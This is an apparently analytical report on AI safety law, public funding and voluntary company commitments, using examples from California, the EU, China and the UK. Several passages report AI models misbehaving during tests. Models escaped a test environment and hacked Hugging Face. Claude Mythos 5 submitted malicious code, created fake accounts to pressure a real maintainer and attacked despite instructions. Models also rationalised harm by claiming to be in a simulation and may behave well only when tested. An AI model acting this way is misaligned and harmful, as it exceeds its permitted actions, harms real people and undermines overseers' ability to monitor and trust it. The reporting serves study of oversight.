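| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, much as in California | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
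| China's measures on generative AI | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Filter training data and test answers; many must register before launch | Set by other laws; officials can also suspend a service | August 2023 |

In Europe, every developer of a general-purpose model must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale dangers that developers of the most advanced models must address, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models are expected to have a safety framework, run tests and report on each model. Most of the large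 developers signed the code. Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety chapter, but the Act still binds both companies.

An amendment to the Act in July 2026 left these duties unchanged but postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Those rules were due to start that August. They now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have safety rules of their own, such as toys (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Companies already selling AI that generates text, images or sound also got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add marks that let software recognise the output as artificial.

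California lets each large developer write its own safety framework, but the developer must then follow it. Illinois has passed a comparable law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's approach. It argues that a law should first produce evidence about the risks, because writing detailed rules now may entrench bad ones and waiting may leave the public exposed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls compulsory disclosure the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Winshell (2025) was less impressed, reporting in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California had traded away safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying.

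Chinese regulators tell developers much more precisely what to test. Under a 2024 technical standard, a developer keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a large sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should. Unacceptable content includes discrimination and violence, but political content, such as attacks on the socialist system, comes first on the list. These rules are evidence of what a government can compel, but not of what democratic pressure achieves, because Chinese voters did not choose them.

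### Two models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to. The break-in exposed gaps in both the Californian and the European rules.

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 generally requires a loss of control to be reported only if someone dies or is hurt, unless the model has deceived its developer. The hacks therefore fell outside the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake. He had written a broader bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

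OpenAI had opposed SB 53. A month after the break-in, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company may have learned something from the accident or wanted to look responsible. Either way, the accident seems to have influenced OpenAI more than the original law did.

In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 as it stood (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the group said it had not done so for its latest models. The allegation is not a court finding, but it shows how SB 53 can turn a company's own promise into a legal duty. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is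 harder to break.

California's fines may be too small to matter much. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue could save $10 million by skipping a test that its framework promised. If California had a 50% chance of catching it and imposed the $1 million maximum for one violation, the expected fine would be $500,000. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million, so even a 2% chance of that fine would outweigh the savings. The developer might still run the test in California to avoid embarrassment or because it thinks the test is useful.

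European officials had stronger powers but had only just received them. From 2 August, they could demand documents, test a model themselves and order a developer to reduce its risks. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By Olson's count, OpenAI's safety staff alone is more than five times as large.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most advanced models had to answer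 extra questions about their safety duties. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents.

By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which made sense when an unreleased model couldn't harm anyone outside the lab.

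### Paperwork and engineering

Developers have produced more documents, and the Future of Life Institute observed that several published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The practice began before any law required it, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks by mid-2024, but the laws did lead to some revisions and prompted some other companies to follow.

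Incident reports are easier to trace to a law. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. But according to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. A report that arrives after the news does little to help officials respond, though it may contain details the company would not have published.

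Labelling is the best European example of a legal duty that requires engineering. A company's software has to mark artificial content, so a written policy isn't enough. By early August, more than 180 organisations had signed the EU's separate code on labelling, including OpenAI. Its system combines a record of a file's origin with an invisible watermark, and now covers sound too. OpenAI was already labelling images before the duty began, so the law probably did more to speed up this work than to start it. Labels address deception, not the dangers that the Act associates with the most advanced models.

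China's rules have had the clearest effect on the models themselves. Chinese chatbots refuse political questions that foreign ones answer, and it is hard to think of a commercial reason for that. Yet all three Chinese developers in the AI Safety Index got an F for existential safety. Developers did the work that officials tested for, but much less other safety work.

Paperwork can still improve engineering. A developer that has to summarise its tests for a dangerous ability must run some or lie to a regulator. An engineer who wants another week of testing can also point to a published promise and a possible fine. But a developer could answer most requests for information by having lawyers describe what its engineers were already doing. Developers disclose too little about their staff to show whether the laws led them to hire engineers or lawyers.

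To measure a law's effect, researchers would need to know what the same developers would have done without it, which they can't observe. Comparing regions doesn't help much either, because most developers sell the same model everywhere. The revenue threshold in California's SB 53 allows a rough comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers above the threshold ran 10 safety tests per model before the law and 16 afterwards, while developers just below it went from 4 to 8. The larger companies added 6 tests, but the smaller ones added 4 without being subject to the law's main duties, so the law might account for only 2 of the 6.

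Even that estimate would be unreliable, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and the smaller ones may copy the larger ones, which would hide part of the law's effect. The European rules and the July break-in also came in the same year as SB 53, so a researcher could not easily tell whether a company acted because it feared regulators or because it feared another break-in.

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

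A law that adds only paperwork wastes some money. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a worse outcome, in which a minimum safety standard leaves the product less safe than it would be with no rule.

In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a deployer adapts it for a particular use. Each can pay to make the system safer and more capable, with the deployer starting from the levels of safety and capability the developer reached. Customers pay more for a safer and more capable product, and the two companies share the revenue.

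In their simplest example, scaled up to dollars, each point of safety brings in $1 million, which the two companies split equally. A company's cost, in millions of dollars, is the number of points it adds, squared and then divided by 100, so each point costs more than the one before. A company stops at 25 points because the next would cost it more than the $500,000 it would receive. The profits in the table come from safety alone.

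| Minimum safety standard | Points from developer | Points from deployer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $19 million | $19 million |
| 30 for the deployer's product | 25 | 25 | 50 | $19 million | $19 million |
| 40 for the deployer's product | 0 | 40 | **40** | $20 million | $4 million |
| 60 for the deployer's product | 0 | 60 | 60 | $30 million | −$6 million |
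| 50 for the developer's model and 100 for the deployer's product | 50 | 50 | 100 | $25 million | $25 million |

A minimum of 40 can make the product less safe, even though it would have reached 50 anyway, because the minimum changes what happens if the developer does nothing. Without a rule, the deployer would add its usual 25 points and stop, and the developer would lose revenue. With the rule, the deployer has to raise safety to 40 on its own. The developer then collects half of $40 million without spending anything, which is slightly more than it earned before. The deployer pays for all the safety work and stops at the legal minimum.

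In this example, any minimum between 37.5 and 50 lowers safety. A minimum of 60 raises it, but the deployer loses money on safety and stays in business only because it also earns money from the model's abilities. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard backfires whenever costs follow this kind of formula and both companies would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. The effect also appeared in simulations where the companies learned about the rule before negotiating how to share the revenue.

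The last row of the table is more encouraging, because a strict standard for both companies doubles the product's safety and makes them both richer. They could not have reached that result through a non-binding agreement. Once the developer had done its part, the deployer would save money by stopping early, and the developer knows this.

In the model, a rule that applies only to the developer never backfires. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Europe's rules for general-purpose models all apply to developers, so they mostly avoid this problem. Europe's postponed high-risk rules fall largely on companies further down the supply chain. If those rules turn out weaker than what the market already provides, they are more likely to backfire than the developer rules. Nobody has yet shown that a safety law has backfired this way in practice.

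### Why Tsoy finds no backfiring

Tsoy also models a developer and the companies that build on its model, but in Tsoy's version a minimum standard never reduces safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simple cost formula and not modelling competition among deployers or bargaining in detail. Bargaining alone can't explain it, because standards could still backfire in Laufer and colleagues' simulations when the companies negotiated. The more important difference is how a deployer reacts to a developer that does little safety work.

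In Tsoy's model, a deployer that wants 100 training examples buys 70 if the developer's own training is worth 30, and all 100 if the developer does nothing. A legal minimum of 80 changes nothing, because the total would reach 100 either way. In the other model, the deployer adds 25 points no matter what it receives, so the rule gives the developer a new way to make the deployer do more.

In Tsoy's analysis, a developer that does too little work on its model also bears part of the cost. The companies negotiate the fee after the developer has trained the model, and a deployer that expects a large training bill won't pay as much for access. In the simulations by Laufer and colleagues, the companies agree on their shares before either does any work, so the deployer bears the whole cost of making up the shortfall.

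Which model fits depends on the kind of harm. A travel agency that loses customers over bad refund advice will correct the advice even if the developer didn't, as Tsoy assumes. It has much less reason to make up for missing safeguards against misuse, because the victims are strangers. If a law made the agency responsible for a low standard of protection, the developer might well leave the work to the agency, which knows far less about the AI model. But a large developer also sells directly to consumers and to businesses that no such law covers, and it would lose some of that revenue by making its AI model less safe.

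### What stricter rules cost

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum above the deployers' own target does make products safer, but it also has a drawback. The table continues the earlier case, in which each training example costs $100 and avoidable accidents cost the deployer $1 million divided by the total number of examples. The developer still trains on 30 examples. Suppose also that the chatbot saves the deployer $25,000 before the costs of training, accidents and access.

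| Legal minimum | Examples the deployer buys | Cost of training | Cost of accidents | Left from the $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or 80 | 70 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| 120 | 90 | $9,000 | $8,333 | $7,667 |
| 200 | 170 | $17,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| 300 | 270 | $27,000 | $3,333 | −$5,333 |

A minimum of 120 prevents a sixth of the avoidable accidents and costs the deployer only $333. A minimum of 300 would prevent two-thirds of them if the deployer kept the chatbot, but the deployer would do better to drop it. Customers would then avoid all chatbot accidents but lose the chatbot's benefits. That might be a good outcome if the accidents greatly harmed other people, whose losses don't appear in the table.

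A regulator could instead audit the developer and require it to do more training. In the earlier example with four deployers, the developer stopped at 100 training examples, although 400 would have saved the companies $1,000 overall. Requiring 400 would save that money but prevent no accidents, because the deployers would buy less training themselves. To make the products safer through the developer alone, the regulator would have to require more than 10,000 examples, at a cost of about $100,000, because the developer's examples carry over poorly to each deployer's task. Too strict an audit could also drive the developer out of the market.

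Fines for accidents raise the cost of each accident and let the deployer decide how to respond, so no one has to choose a minimum. With the same formula, a fine that quadrupled the cost of accidents would double the deployer's training target, from 100 examples to 200. Like a minimum, fines reduce profits and may discourage companies from using AI at all. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but taxpayers have to fund them, and they have to go to the right company. Subsidizing the developer doesn't make the product safer as long as deployers are still adding training to reach their own target.

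Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly, with fines large enough to deter anyone from breaking it. European officials can impose fines that large but have only 36 people to evaluate models, and California's maximum fine is less than many developers spend on a test. Making a table like the one above also requires an estimate of how much each extra test reduces the danger, and no regulator has one for loss of control.

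### Private regulators

If a government can't hire enough experts, it might rely on companies that can. In 2019, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets". The government would decide what AI companies have to achieve and license private regulators to check that they do. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of detecting danger. They could have powers such as imposing fines or revoking a licence.

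*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) finds that paying private regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch does not work. It compares bounties with "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays every private regulator but takes the money back if it later discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour.

Under their standard settings, converted to dollars, a good regulator spends $1 million more per company than a poor one. The good regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while the poor one never does. The government's payment is $1.2 million. AI companies compete in pairs and can see how good their regulator is before they decide how careful to be. The table gives a regulator's profit per company, in millions of dollars.

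| How AI companies behave | Good regulator, bounty | Poor regulator, bounty | Good regulator, vigilant | Poor regulator, vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful only if the regulator is good | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always careful | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always careless | −0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

Under a bounty, a good regulator frightens companies into being careful, so it finds nothing wrong and earns nothing. It stops investing, and the companies go back to cutting corners. New dangers could then go unnoticed. Bova and colleagues compare this to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Under vigilant incentives, a good regulator keeps its payment when companies behave well, and a poor one loses it when they don't. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of doing the job properly.

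The middle row shows a weakness of vigilant incentives. If companies are careful whatever happens, a poor regulator makes $1 million more than a good one, so regulators grow complacent and some companies eventually take advantage of this. In the model, the market moves back and forth between vigilance and neglect. A government agency that always inspected equally well would deter more unsafe behaviour.

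Bova and colleagues still prefer the private market, because the government agency would also slow companies down when the danger didn't justify it. Private regulators give up when they can't change how companies behave, as in the last row, and this limits the damage from unnecessary regulation. But that argument depends heavily on who suffers from a disaster. In the basic model, a company that has a disaster loses its own prize and nobody else is hurt, so society is better off if companies accept a 50% chance of disaster to finish four times as fast. Bova and colleagues find that excessive regulation stops being an important concern once outsiders bear a large share of the harm, which removes much of the case for preferring private regulators.

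The government would still need experts under this scheme, because it can take a payment back only if officials find some of the failures that private regulators missed. Good firms may refuse to become private regulators if one missed danger could ruin them. AI companies also have the same reason to prefer a lenient regulator as they have to prefer a lenient auditor. The model has 50 AI companies and 50 regulators, but only a few companies build frontier AI, so a private regulator that lost Anthropic or OpenAI as a client could lose a large part of its income.

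## What do governments pay for, as funders and as customers?

A government can pay for safety work by employing researchers, giving grants or cutting companies' taxes, instead of ordering companies to do the work. It is also a large customer, and its contract terms can lead a developer to do more safety work or to drop limits the developer would rather keep.

### Research that nobody can sell

Suppose a tool for testing AI agents costs $4 million to build and would be worth $1 million to each of ten developers. No developer will build it alone. They could split the cost at $400,000 each, but each would prefer to let the other nine pay. A company could build the tool and sell it, but any price would keep out some university researchers, even though letting them use it would cost nothing. A government can pay for the tool with taxes and give it away. Blomquist and colleagues therefore treat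 the public-good view of AI safety as an argument for more public investment.

The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside Britain's technology ministry, has released several tools, including Inspect, free software for testing models, and Transect, which helps people follow what an AI agent did during a test. The institute also studies safeguards for models that anyone can download. In October 2026 it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of biological models of this kind works well, but that further training may undo the effect.

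A public body can also compare competing products more credibly than their sellers can. In July the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models at hacking. Readers would have had more reason to doubt the same result from an American developer, which would have had a commercial interest in it.

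### Small budgets

The table lists sums that governments have announced for some of the main institutes and grant programmes. The sums come from different years, so they show the scale of public funding better than its current level.

| Funder | Sum | Year of figure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | 2025 | Testing and research |
| The institute's Alignment Project | £27 million | 2026 | Grants for alignment research |
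| ARIA, a British research agency | £59 million over several years | 2024 | Mathematical guarantees of how AI systems behave |
| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Up to $10 million | 2024 | Testing and standards |
| US National Science Foundation, with private donors | $20 million | 2023 | University research on safe machine learning |
| Canada's AI safety institute | C$50 million over five years | 2024 | Research and testing |
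| Australia's AI safety institute | A$29.9 million | 2025 | Testing and advice to government |

Together these sums come to less than $300 million. That total may count some money twice, and several of the sums have to last for years. Meta alone spent about $70 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, or roughly $190 million a day, so the total would cover about a day and a half of Meta's spending.

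That comparison is a little unfair, because Meta's data centres also run its social networks and safety research needs people more than buildings. Developers' spending on safety staff is a better comparison. Four leading developers spend about $750 million a year on them, using the earlier assumption of $2 million a person. The public sums come to perhaps $150 million a year, or a fifth as much, when spread over the years they cover.

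The Alignment Project announced its first 60 grants in February 2026. If they used the whole £27 million fund, they would average £450,000, compared with a maximum of £200,000 in an earlier programme that funded 20 projects. Some of the fund's money is private, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the total.

### The institute's own accident

In July 2026 the UK institute was testing whether models could break into a simulated computer network. It had given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking, to see everything they could do. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Some of the models had started to act against real people and organisations.

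Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 attempts. Most of the problems came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which went beyond the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst of these, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

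The institute disclosed the incident within a week and published a longer investigation in October. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run from just before the attack, with a program standing in for the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked in every trial, although it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

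Six of the seven models in this experiment, which came from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm.

Mythos 5 often justified an attack by concluding, on poor evidence, that its target was part of the simulation. In some cases it decided the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such files too. Such reasoning could mislead a monitoring system that reads a model's thoughts to detect misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise other testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation.

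Anthropic cooperated with the investigation and published its own investigation on the same day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the model's behaviour concerning and acknowledges that it affected real people and organisations. The two organisations shared their findings, and a few researchers at each could read the unredacted records. The institute is also giving the records to METR, the nonprofit evaluator, for an independent review.

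Anthropic could have studied Mythos 5 itself, but the institute had less at stake in how the results looked. It could also read the full written reasoning of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI would be unlikely to show a competitor. Anthropic's newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness may explain part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5. Customers need to know which explanation is right, because a model that behaves well only during tests could still be dangerous in use.

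The institute made the attack possible by allowing internet access, so public researchers can be careless too. It has since stopped allowing this access by default and has added monitoring. Private testing went wrong in a similar way that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems because another organisation's test environment was misconfigured.

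### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute that helped make Claude the most downloaded app in the United States began with a Department of Defense contract. Anthropic won the two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, in July 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude.

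Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and couldn't see how the department was using the model.

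On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business.

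Losing the agreement would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company presented evidence that the wider ban might cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Unlike an ordinary customer, a government can also order other customers to leave.

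The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he labelled it a danger. MeriTalk reported that her ruling permanently blocked one designation but left the department free to choose another supplier.

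On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in its information systems. For now, the department can keep Claude out of those systems, including where contractors work on them, but it can't forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

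On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a prediction.

The dispute gives other developers a reason not to set limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the September ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, also complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*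 (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic based its contractual limits partly on its own tests of what Claude could do reliably. The limits are not themselves safety research or engineering, but a company has less reason to run such tests if it can't act on the results.

### Is pressure from the president democratic?

Voters elected the president who appointed Hegseth, and there is a good case for letting elected leaders, rather than a company, decide how the armed forces fight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly accepted that military decisions belong to the department. If the department had simply bought from a supplier with looser terms, that would have been democratic pressure, even though it worked against a safety limit, because the department would have been spending public money as elected leaders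 wished.

The wider ban is much harder to describe that way. Judge Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised them in the press. Voters learn about the dangers of government policy partly from such criticism, so punishing it weakens democratic pressure.

There is also little sign that the demand for unrestricted use came from the public. The most visible public reaction was a boycott of OpenAI for taking a Pentagon contract, though people who join boycotts are not typical voters. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, which included proposals for regulating AI in warfare, people generally preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. Participants did not choose between a government and a company in a dispute over a weapon, so the experiment can't settle which side Americans would have taken.

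### Tax relief and purchasing rules

Governments can also financially reward developers for being careful. In AI Frontiers, the law professor Yonathan Arbel proposes a tax credit for safety research, modelled on a 1983 American law that gave drug companies a credit for work on rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of drugs for these diseases in the following decades. Arbel argues that the companies already had plenty of money and that the credit changed what they spent it on.

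A credit for AI safety might have to be very large to change what developers do. In the earlier example, a developer bears a tenth of the harm its model might cause. Moving from basic to thorough testing costs it $10 million and saves it $3 million, so it would need a credit of more than 70% to change its decision. A 25% credit would not be enough, but it would give $25 million a year to a developer that already spends $100 million a year on safety, even if that developer did nothing new. The government could avoid much of that waste by paying only for increases in spending.

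Companies might also relabel ordinary product development, such as training from human feedback, as safety research. Arbel proposes audits, and doubts that companies would scheme to divert a modest subsidy into making models more capable, since they already have strong reasons to fund that work. But companies could claim the subsidy without diverting any money, by continuing the same research and describing it differently on a tax form.

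Arbel also suggests a credit for customers who choose AI systems with a safety certificate. With a 10% credit, a business that spends $1 million a year on AI would save $100,000 by choosing a certified system, even if it couldn't judge the system's safety features itself. Foreign developers would have the same reason as American ones to qualify. But the cost to the government would grow with certified sales, reaching $10 billion a year on sales of $100 billion. The credit would also reward only what certifiers can test, which favours resistance to known attacks over the prevention of unfamiliar disasters.

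Purchasing rules are cheaper because the government is buying AI anyway. Arbel proposes giving developers with good safety records priority for federal contracts and faster security clearances. But purchasing rules can also work against safety. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into all its AI contracts.

Grants do more for research that leads to no product than for work that companies would pay for themselves. Tsoy found that subsidising a developer may make safety cheaper without making products safer. A government could also build its own AI. In the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a cautious public project makes private developers more careful, but the budgets in the table are far too small to build a frontier model.

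### Access, staff and elections

Public researchers often need permission from the companies they study. The UK institute works with OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary arrangements, so a developer that disliked its findings could offer less access next time. OpenAI is also one of the institute's donors. The institute has still published unwelcome results, reporting in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. But outsiders can't tell whether it has softened or dropped other findings. A legal right to test models, which European officials now have, would make researchers less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

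Governments also have trouble hiring, since AI companies can usually pay more and hire faster. The UK institute nevertheless hired 23 researchers in about four months after October 2023, so a government that makes hiring a priority can move quickly. The institute is now experienced, but it relies on cooperation. The European Union has strong legal powers and few people to use them.

A new government can change an institute's purpose or close it. The UK institute began under a Conservative government and survived Labour's victory in 2024. In 2025 both the UK and US institutes dropped "safety" from their names, but their work changed less than the new names might suggest. The UK institute announced its 60 alignment grants a year after the change. The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together in 2024 and were still testing models together in July 2026.

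A research group that needs five years to train specialists and test an uncertain idea can't plan around a budget that legislators reconsider every year. Company budgets aren't necessarily more stable. OpenAI, for example, disbanded its superalignment team. A grant that commits the whole sum at the start protects the group better from both elections and changes in company strategy.

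## Why do companies make safety promises, and why do they weaken them?

AI companies have also made voluntary commitments, which are public promises to do safety work that no law or contract requires. Because no law enforces these promises, a company can weaken them without paying a fine. Four leading developers weakened theirs in 2025 and 2026, shortly before three of their chief executives called for a joint slowdown.

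### Promising enough to prevent a law

One explanation for such promises comes from economists who studied pollution. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) proposed that companies restrain themselves to head off a law. When companies began protecting the environment voluntarily, Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, called the sudden change "strange, if not downright suspicious". It might have had an innocent cause, though, since cutting waste at a factory may also cut pollution.

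People who want a law have to organise and lobby for it, which is expensive. They will do so only if the law would give them much more than they already have. A company can therefore keep them out of politics by giving them part of what they want.

Suppose a law would require 100 points of safety, each worth $1 million to the public, and a campaign for it would cost $20 million and have a 50% chance of success. If the company does nothing, the campaign has an expected benefit of $50 million, so it is worth running. If the company has already promised 60 points, the law would add only 40. The expected benefit is then $20 million, and the campaign no longer pays. The smallest promise that prevents a campaign is

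*L* − *F* / (*pv*)

where *L* is the number of points the law would require, *F* is the cost of the campaign, *p* is its chance of success and *v* is the value of each point. In the table, the company's cost in millions of dollars is the number of points squared, divided by 200.

| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Smallest promise that prevents it | Cost of the promise | Expected cost of the law if the company promises nothing |
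|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75 points | $28 million | $40 million |
| 50% | 60 points | $18 million | $25 million |
| 25% | 20 points | $2 million | $12.5 million |
| 20% or less | None | Nothing | Nothing, because a campaign isn't worth running |

In the second row, the promise saves the company $7 million on average. The public gets $60 million of safety from the promise, compared with an expected $30 million from a campaign after paying for it. Maxwell and his co-authors also find conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off.

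The theory also predicts that promises will get weaker when a law becomes less likely. If the campaign's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%, the company can cut its promise by two-thirds, even though its product is as dangerous as before. It may also break its promise once the campaigners have disbanded, because they would have to raise another $20 million. A promise is therefore worth most to the public when outsiders can check it and quickly revive the campaign.

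Maxwell and colleagues used membership in conservation groups as a sign of how likely regulation was, and found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals when membership grew. But those members might also have sued polluters or avoided their products, so fear of a new law may not explain the whole effect.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. These included testing models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later. Regulation was a credible threat at the time because Congress was holding hearings on AI and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered substantially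 the same issues.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was about half of the available marks, although OpenAI got 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them got zero. They may have done more than outsiders could verify, since a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret.

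At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Four more companies signed later. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks companies had published, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored 52%.

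Those criteria are much stricter than the Seoul text, so a company can score low without having broken its promise. But the companies that signed in Seoul did promise to publish a framework, and one of them, Mistral, still had none when the Future of Life Institute graded it in 2026. The agreement contained no penalty for breaking that promise.

The threat of federal regulation was already fading when the frameworks were due. President Trump had cancelled his predecessor's order on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025 (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Many companies published their frameworks anyway, perhaps because European rules were still coming, or because they had already done most of the work.

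GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that companies' safety frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If companies hoped the frameworks would prevent laws, they failed. A company could still have gained, since a law based on its own practices is cheaper to obey than one officials write from scratch.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

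Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set capability levels and the safeguards each required. As GovAI explains, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

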